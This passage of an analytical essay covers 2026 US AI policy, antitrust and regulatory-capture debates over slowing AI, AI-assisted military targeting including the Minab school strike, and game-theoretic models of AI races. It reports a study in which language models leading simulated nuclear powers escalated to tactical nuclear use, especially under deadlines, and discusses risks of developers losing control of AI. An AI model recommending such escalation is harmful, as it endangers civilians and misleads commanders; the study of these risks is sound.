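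The Trump administration initially opposed rules of this kind. Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office in 2025. Mythos changed the administration's approach, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the White House had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

On May 21, Trump was due to sign an executive order on government review of AI models, but he dropped it hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way" of America's lead in AI (the newsletter binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns about the draft (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the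 government's review period from 90 days to 30 (the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary procedure:

1. Officials design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
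2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The review therefore comes before a staged release as well as a public one. But the trigger is skill at hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or evading its developer's controls wouldn't qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order also rules out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing.

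The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days later. On June 26, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In light of these events, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, called the program "voluntary" in name only, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

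The think tank is a long-standing opponent of Trump, but the facts support much of its argument. OpenAI waited for approval that no statute required. The administration finalized its testing framework in August without publishing it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said on October 13 that it was still secret. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. Without public criteria, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for political reasons. That risk is hard to dismiss because the administration had already tried to blacklist Anthropic in a contract dispute.

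The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and give companies access to the courts. Amodei's plan reflects the same concern about process, although it would give the government much broader powers.

In late September, the White House also got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

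### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Amodei had few public allies on the details, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a poor reception outside Anthropic.

Good arguments support the charge. Anthropic can afford risk assessments, security staff and resident evaluators, and it already does much of what the law would require. A new competitor would have to pay for all this before earning any revenue. Regulators would need to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work, or hope to work, for the companies they would regulate. A limit on the pace of progress could also keep the current leaders ahead by giving other companies fewer chances to overtake them.

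A cautious regulator might block developers that publish their models' weights more often than companies that sell access through their own servers, because published weights can't be recalled. In July, supporters of open-weight models published a letter defending them, which Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on such models, according to Willison. However, a rule can exclude a competitor without explicitly banning it.

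The best reply is to apply the rules only to very large developers. SB 27's threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would exempt almost every startup, and SB 53 likewise reserves its stricter duties for companies with large revenues. In one respect, the waiting period would also hurt the company with the best model most, because it would give up the most by not using that model for research. Several of these rules would also take away freedoms Anthropic would rather keep, such as deciding when a model is safe enough to train.

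A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the proposed rules are justified. The charge of self-interest is most convincing against rules with vague triggers, because officials would have to rely on the leading companies to interpret them. It is weaker against a fixed waiting period with a high spending threshold. Congress could also reduce the industry's influence by paying for government testers, as Amodei's plan would allow, instead of leaving testing to licensed firms that depend on the industry for business.

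### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree with each other to slow down may break the law. On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

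The antitrust objection has some force. Customers benefit when developers compete to offer better models at lower prices, and an agreement to improve products more slowly would reduce that benefit. American courts have also been unsympathetic to competitors who say they restrain trade to protect public safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defense from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price.

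But the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made a deal, and competitors may legally lobby together for a law even if it would help them at others' expense. If the suit rests only on public statements in favor of slowing down, it looks weak.

The legal risk depends heavily on who sets the limit. A waiting period imposed by Congress would be fairly safe because it would involve no agreement among companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also fairly safe because the company adopted it alone. Altman and Brockman's proposal carries the most risk because competing developers would agree on how capable their products may become.

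Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could let companies share information about accidents and test methods, because sharing it is much easier to defend legally than agreeing on when to release products. Guidance probably wouldn't be enough to protect a shared cap on capabilities.

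### The cost of delay

Slower progress would also delay any benefits from AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a delay of even a few months would mean many more deaths. Three successive waits of 90 days could delay the third new model by as much as nine months.

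The actual delay would probably be shorter. During the wait, the company could still sell the new model, and its staff could continue their research with older ones. Scientists working on a disease would therefore have the new model at once, though its successor would arrive somewhat later. The power to block a release or a training run is more harmful, because a block could last indefinitely. OpenAI's delay with GPT-5.6 was fairly short, with 12 days between the limited launch and the report of government approval. Fable may have been unavailable for as long as 11 weeks.

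Delay can also prevent harm or give people time to prepare for it. Software makers used the restricted release of Mythos Preview to prepare. Nobody can reliably calculate whether delay does more good than harm, since that depends on how likely a disaster is and how much safer a few more months would make the next model. A 90-day wait would improve safety very little if researchers did nothing with the time.

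If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world much safer. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from renting American data centers. He also wants better protection against theft and against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. The argument for slowing down at home therefore depends partly on a disputed trade policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year.

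### Whether the plans are too weak

Many people who worry about superintelligence think these plans require too little. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 mainly because it could allow time to move to a more lasting slowdown. A wait of 14 days, or even 90, is enough only if researchers can discover a model's dangerous tendencies in that time and know how to correct them. If understanding such a system takes years, a short wait would do more to delay a disaster than to make one less likely.

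Developers could also evade the rules by training a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. They could spread research over several companies to stay below a spending threshold, or move the work out of California. Regulators could prevent some of this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full review, and by treating affiliated companies as one.

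Self-imposed rules are weaker still. Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, however careful the others are. By his own reasoning, Anthropic's voluntary steps, OpenAI's proposal and the White House accord cannot protect the public. They are useful mainly for testing whether a rule is workable before a legislature imposes it. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, could show how much a waiting period slows research and whether staff use it to find problems they would otherwise have missed.

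A law that gave an independent agency power to stop a dangerous training run would be a serious constraint, but its chances in Washington look poor for now. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority was possible but unlikely. State laws don't need the president's signature, so the first binding limits on how AI helps build its successors may come from California.

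## Whether people keep control when AI helps choose targets

Both sides in the treaty debate agree that a person decides on every attack, and companies whose software proposes targets point out that an officer approves them. But an officer can approve a strike without controlling it in any useful sense. To control it, the officer needs time to check the target and information other than the software's own data to check it against.

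### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming is a major reason drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous. Jammers near the front often cut a small attack drone's radio link during the final approach, so many drones can now steer themselves into a target the operator has already marked. Ukrainian companies sell this equipment openly, so its use is well established. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

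A person picks the target for these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons, but the operator can't call off the attack once the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers the last kilometer in 36 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. Armies already accept this loss of control with artillery, since crews can't recall a shell, and the loss stays small as long as the drone flies only a short distance without the link.

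There is less evidence of drones that pick their own targets. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked this way on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither source is neutral, since Saker sells the drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Ukrainian companies that spoke to the reporter leave the final strike to a person because they consider the risk to civilians too high. If they are holding back because of poor accuracy, they may change their minds as the software improves.

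### Target lists in Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that AI had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where analysts used to produce about 50 a year.

A second system, Lavender, is much more controversial because it marks people. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army's own checks had found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

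The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check the army's account or the one it disputes.

If the officers are right, the approval was close to a formality, both because it was quick and because it checked only that the target was a man. That check can catch one kind of mistake, but it can't show whether the man is a militant, so an officer who spent ten minutes on it would hardly have done better.

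### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The software company Palantir supplies the system, which grew out of Project Maven, the program Google abandoned. It combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and helps officers find and rank possible targets.

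Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which ran the American side of the war. He said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

It is less clear how many of the targets came from software. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest that software puts at the top of a list is much like a suggested target.

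Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one strike every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long people had to approve each one. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can start long before the first missile is launched. In this war, reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours ahead, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

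The time available for each target depends on how many people reviewed them and for how long. If 50 teams had shared 1,000 targets and worked in shifts for 48 hours, each target would have received 2.4 hours of a team's attention. Five teams working for 24 hours would have had about seven minutes per target. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers or how many proposed targets they rejected. The number of rejections would be especially informative, because if reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the list was excellent or they weren't really reviewing it.

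The number of targets is still a problem. If 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date, a list of 1,000 contains about ten wrong sites. Reviewers might catch nine of them by comparing every site with recent pictures, but they will catch none if they only consult the same database, however much time they have.

Software can add its own errors. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The current version is probably better, but a reviewer would need to know by how much.

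| Use | Software's part | Person's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in Ukraine after jamming | Steers to a marked target | Chooses the target, but can't call off the attack once the link fails | Confirmed |
| Drones in Ukraine that pick targets | Searches and selects | Launches the drone | Claimed by a manufacturer and by an enemy |
| The Gospel in Gaza | Proposes targets | Approves them | Use confirmed, quality of review disputed |
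| Lavender in Gaza | Marks people as suspected militants | Approves them, reportedly in about 20 seconds | Reported by six officers, disputed by the army |
| Maven in Iran | Helps find and rank targets | Approves them | Use confirmed, software's share of the choices unclear |

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a U.S. attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

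The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. The legal analysis site Just Security points out that no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to The Washington Post (2026). The images also show that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink, according to The New York Times (2026). But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labeled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command.

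People had several chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the relevant databases weren't connected, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The agency had also paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

Three sources told CNN that closer to the strike, officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and did so for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The final reviewers could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with older ones, but it is unclear whether anybody did. Semafor notes that without that comparison,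 they had little reason to doubt the label. Before the war, the Pentagon had also scaled back its office for protecting civilians, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

The role of AI in the school bombing is still disputed. Officials told The New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the military had selected the target, according to Futurism. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed overreliance on AI, along with old data and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation (*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

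Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His ignorance is plausible, since Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, but it means the company can't tell the public whether Claude contributed to these deaths.

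These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. If the database labeled the school as a military building, Maven could have recommended it without any software defect, and an officer could have approved it in good faith. Palantir would be right that its program worked, and the officials would be right that people had failed to update the data. A person would have made the final decision, as everyone says, without preventing the strike on the school.

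It is hard to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The same kind of mistake happened without AI in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used an outdated map, and the military's databases didn't show the embassy's new location. AI could plausibly have made such a mistake more likely in Iran by producing targets faster than staff could re-verify them, and the reported "expediency" fits this explanation. But the United States chose when to start the war and the target was a building, so nothing the enemy did prevented officers from taking another day to look at recent pictures.

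Better software might even have helped, because computers are good at the tedious work of comparing old and new images of thousands of sites. The reported alerts suggest that a machine had already flagged the problem. If so, officers trusted the target list too much and gave too little weight to the warnings attached to it.

The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Cooper told Congress on May 19 that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He also conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July,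 according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The findings were still secret on November 26, almost nine months after the attack, according to Newsweek.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The attackers aimed at the building, though that doesn't show they knew it was a school. The investigators called their conduct reckless, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) explains that the mission's report isn't binding, but courts could eventually use its evidence.

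Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. This reading of the law is convincing if the reported facts are right, because the target was fixed and checking public satellite images would have taken little effort.

The proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would not have covered this strike, because a Tomahawk flies to a location that people have chosen. A general requirement of human review, which negotiators deleted from the Geneva draft in 2026, might not have saved the school either, because people did review the target. A more useful rule would require recent evidence from outside the target database that the site is still military.

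### When a deadline changes the advice

Commanders may also ask general-purpose models for advice on how to respond to an enemy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how such models behave under pressure. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

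In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one and informed only the side that had made the choice.

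At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices to that level. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

The games' rules partly explain this. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough gain won the game. Escalation was therefore a good way to win. The prompts also gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk. The 95% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, where using them would hardly count as winning.

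The effect of deadlines is more informative because the scoring was the same with and without them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four it played against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But armed forces still have reason to test any AI adviser under time pressure, since a model that seems cautious in an exercise without a deadline may not be cautious in an emergency.

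Newer models have replaced all three, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. The study also involved no human decision-makers, so it can't show whether a commander would follow a model's advice, question it or ignore it. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is a reason to have an experienced person make the decision, provided that person doesn't simply adopt the model's view.

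### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI advice among about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

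After five practice rounds, each participant did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

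Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. The adviser's suggestion presumably matched their own answer about half the time, giving them no reason to switch, so they probably switched much more often when it differed.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those who got every round right (18%).

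If this pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course on AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Practice at the task itself, with feedback, looks more promising. But the pattern comes from comparing groups of people, and the experiment didn't test the effect of training people in AI.

It also measured reliance better than it measured bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than chance. Someone who is guessing should often take advice from a well-tested system, so relying on it is not necessarily a sign of bias. An older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gives clearer evidence of bias. In a simulated flight task, people with an automated aid missed problems it didn't mention and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments showed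 otherwise. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. That is plausible for a task this simple, but their participants weren't responsible for anyone's life and had no superior waiting for an answer. The experiment is even weaker evidence about a commander who has a file on a building, a legal adviser and several hours. Such a commander might be more careful than the participants, or might assume that someone more junior had already checked.

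Accidents show that trained crews can rely too heavily on an automated system that is wrong or misread one that is right. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an organization that used the automated settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending as if to attack.

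Armed forces could measure how much control their reviewers really have by planting known errors in target lists during exercises, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and counting how many the regular targeting staff catch. They could repeat the test with less time per target, and with the software's recommendation hidden until the reviewer has made a first judgment. A headquarters could use the results to learn how many targets its staff can check in a day before they start missing errors, and set its pace accordingly.

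## Whether rivals can afford to hold back

Governments that oppose limits often argue that they have no choice, because a side that holds back may lose the next war to a rival that doesn't. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made worse decisions than people but made them faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recalled the remark in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. Scharre fears that armies could feel forced to speed up even if their officers don't trust the machines.

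Whether competition makes restraint irrational depends on how much a side gains by arming alone. Two games with invented payoffs illustrate this. In both, rivals A and B choose at the same time to arm (deploy a weapon or rush out an AI system) or to restrain themselves. Each cell gives A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

### When arming alone is the best outcome

| | B restrains | B arms |
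|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each chooses whether to arm or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise beforehand doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

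But rivals usually face the same choice many times. Suppose each side holds back until the other arms, then arms in every later round. A side that cheats gains 1 at once (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *d* be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one, so the round after next counts *d*², and so on. The later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). A side gains nothing overall by cheating if this total is at least 1, which is true when *d* is at least one third.

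A government that cares about next year even half as much as this year would pass that test, so impatience is rarely the main obstacle. The result requires that neither side knows which round is the last. If they knew, both would arm in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the one before. The result also assumes that each side sees what the other did. If cheating might go unnoticed, governments have to care more about the future for restraint to last. Even then, repetition does not guarantee restraint. Two rivals that each expect the other to arm will keep arming forever, because neither can do better by stopping alone.

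The weight a state gives the next round also depends on how likely that round is to happen. A state fighting for its survival may give later rounds very little weight, because there would be none if it lost the war. Rivals will therefore probably find it easier to agree on limits in peacetime than after a war has started.

### When arming alone is worse than mutual restraint

| | B restrains | B arms |
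|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither side wants to arm if the other holds back, because it would get 3 instead of 4, so the only reason to arm is fear that the other side will.

If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from arming. Restraint is at least as good as arming when *p* is two thirds or more. At 70% confidence, A expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from arming, so it restrains itself. At 60%, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it arms. A small loss of trust can therefore start an arms race that neither side wanted.

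*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) says that the United States and China both recognize the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that holding back would help the other. It also warns that calling the contest a race may make it more dangerous. This warning is correct if the rivalry is a stag hunt, because such talk makes each side think the other is less likely to hold back. Such talk would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

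Reassurance helps more in a stag hunt, but promises alone aren't enough there either. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a side that secretly plans to arm still wants its rival to hold back, because here it would then get 3 instead of 2. Each side therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends. A promise is more convincing if keeping it requires a sacrifice or if the other side can see whether it is kept.

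### Which game fits which technology

Battlefield autonomous weapons mostly fit the prisoner's dilemma. A drone that can still find tanks after jamming cuts its radio link is useful to any army, and most useful if the enemy has nothing like it. When the drone makes a mistake, the victims are usually civilians or soldiers near the front, not the government that sent it. An army could well prefer being the only one with such drones to nobody having them. Rivals at peace can still hold back, but that depends on each side expecting a response if it cheats.

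Deciding whether to deploy automated systems that could start or widen a war is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too. A government gains little from being the only one whose missiles might launch by mistake. Scharre compares the danger of a "flash war" to stock market flash crashes, in which trading programs react to each other within milliseconds. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt fighting between two armies in the same way. Scharre expects fighting at this speed to be decades away, which leaves time to agree on limits.

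For advanced AI, whether rivals can hold back depends on how likely its maker is to lose control of it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, the side that arms alone gets 4 if it keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. With a 10% risk of losing control, its expected payoff is 3.6, which is still better than the 3 from mutual restraint. With a 30% risk, its expected payoff is 2.8. Once the risk exceeds 25%, arming alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

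Different estimates of the risk that developers might lose control of their AI systems explain a lot of the disagreement over slowing down. An official who thinks the risk is 2% and a researcher who thinks it is 50% can agree about how rivals behave and still recommend opposite policies. Evidence of this risk would make restraint easier to agree on, provided both governments believed it. If only one did, the other would still prefer to arm.

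The two games leave out many of the actors involved. Dozens of states and many armed groups can build autonomous weapons, so a pact between two powers would cover only part of the problem. Interests also differ within a country. An air force or an AI developer may want a weapon or a contract even if the country as a whole would be better off without it.

### How a race wears away safety

Rivals in AI choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose skill minus precautions is highest wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, everyone suffers the same disaster.

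The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe.

Suppose team A has a skill of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both know it. With enmity at 1, B loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which gives it a score of 0.5. To stay ahead, A can then take precautions of only about 0.3, equal to its lead in skill, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

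If enmity falls to 0.5, a safe win by the rival is half as good as winning. If A takes precautions of 0.6, B gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting A win. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own precautions below 0.3, which would leave it worse off. B therefore lets A win, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%, even though neither side's skill has changed.

Adding teams tends to raise the chance of disaster because it shrinks the leader's margin. If a third team with a skill of 0.7 joins the high-enmity race, A's lead falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

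Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about who is ahead also increases the danger. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and random skill levels between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either skill level, each does best with precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the chance averages 67%, because a team that knows it is behind will risk cutting precautions to catch up, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

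This is a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how capable each developer's AI is, but not a reason to avoid inspecting precautions, because the teams in the model can't make agreements or check on each other. The model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down is also pessimistic. Customers and generals both want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work helps a developer compete.

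### Adoption or a decisive lead

Scharre doesn't think the United States and China are in an arms race in the usual sense, because AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre instead sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed force that works out how to use the technology best, not the one that gets it first. The history of tanks supports this. In 1940, France had at least as many tanks as Germany, many of them better armored, but Germany concentrated its tanks in fast divisions with radios and won in six weeks.

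The budget figure is weaker evidence than the history, because private companies pay for most frontier AI and the Pentagon's share doesn't measure how hard the two countries are competing. If Scharre is right about adoption, though, a rival that deploys a new system a year earlier gains less than it hopes, and the side that holds back loses less. A broad ban would still be a problem because armies learn by using systems, so one that holds back falls behind in experience as well as equipment. This matters much less under a narrow ban, since an army that may not target people autonomously can still practice with missile defenses and anti-radar drones.

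Others think the leader in AI could gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to an article opposing the strategy that Peter Quaranto wrote for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in detail that such an advantage is possible in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to the essay, once AI can automate AI research, decades of military progress could take only a few years, so a lead of even a few months could be decisive. Aschenbrenner adds that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

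If this is right, repeated play offers little hope, because a rival that has already lost can't retaliate. Suppose that arming alone gives a side a permanent lead with probability *q*, and that it then gets 4 in every later round. Otherwise, both sides arm and get 1 in each later round. Restraint then lasts only if *d* is at least 1/(3(1 − *q*)). With no chance of a permanent lead, the threshold is one third, as before. With a 50% chance, the next round must count at least two thirds as much as this one. If the chance is two thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough.

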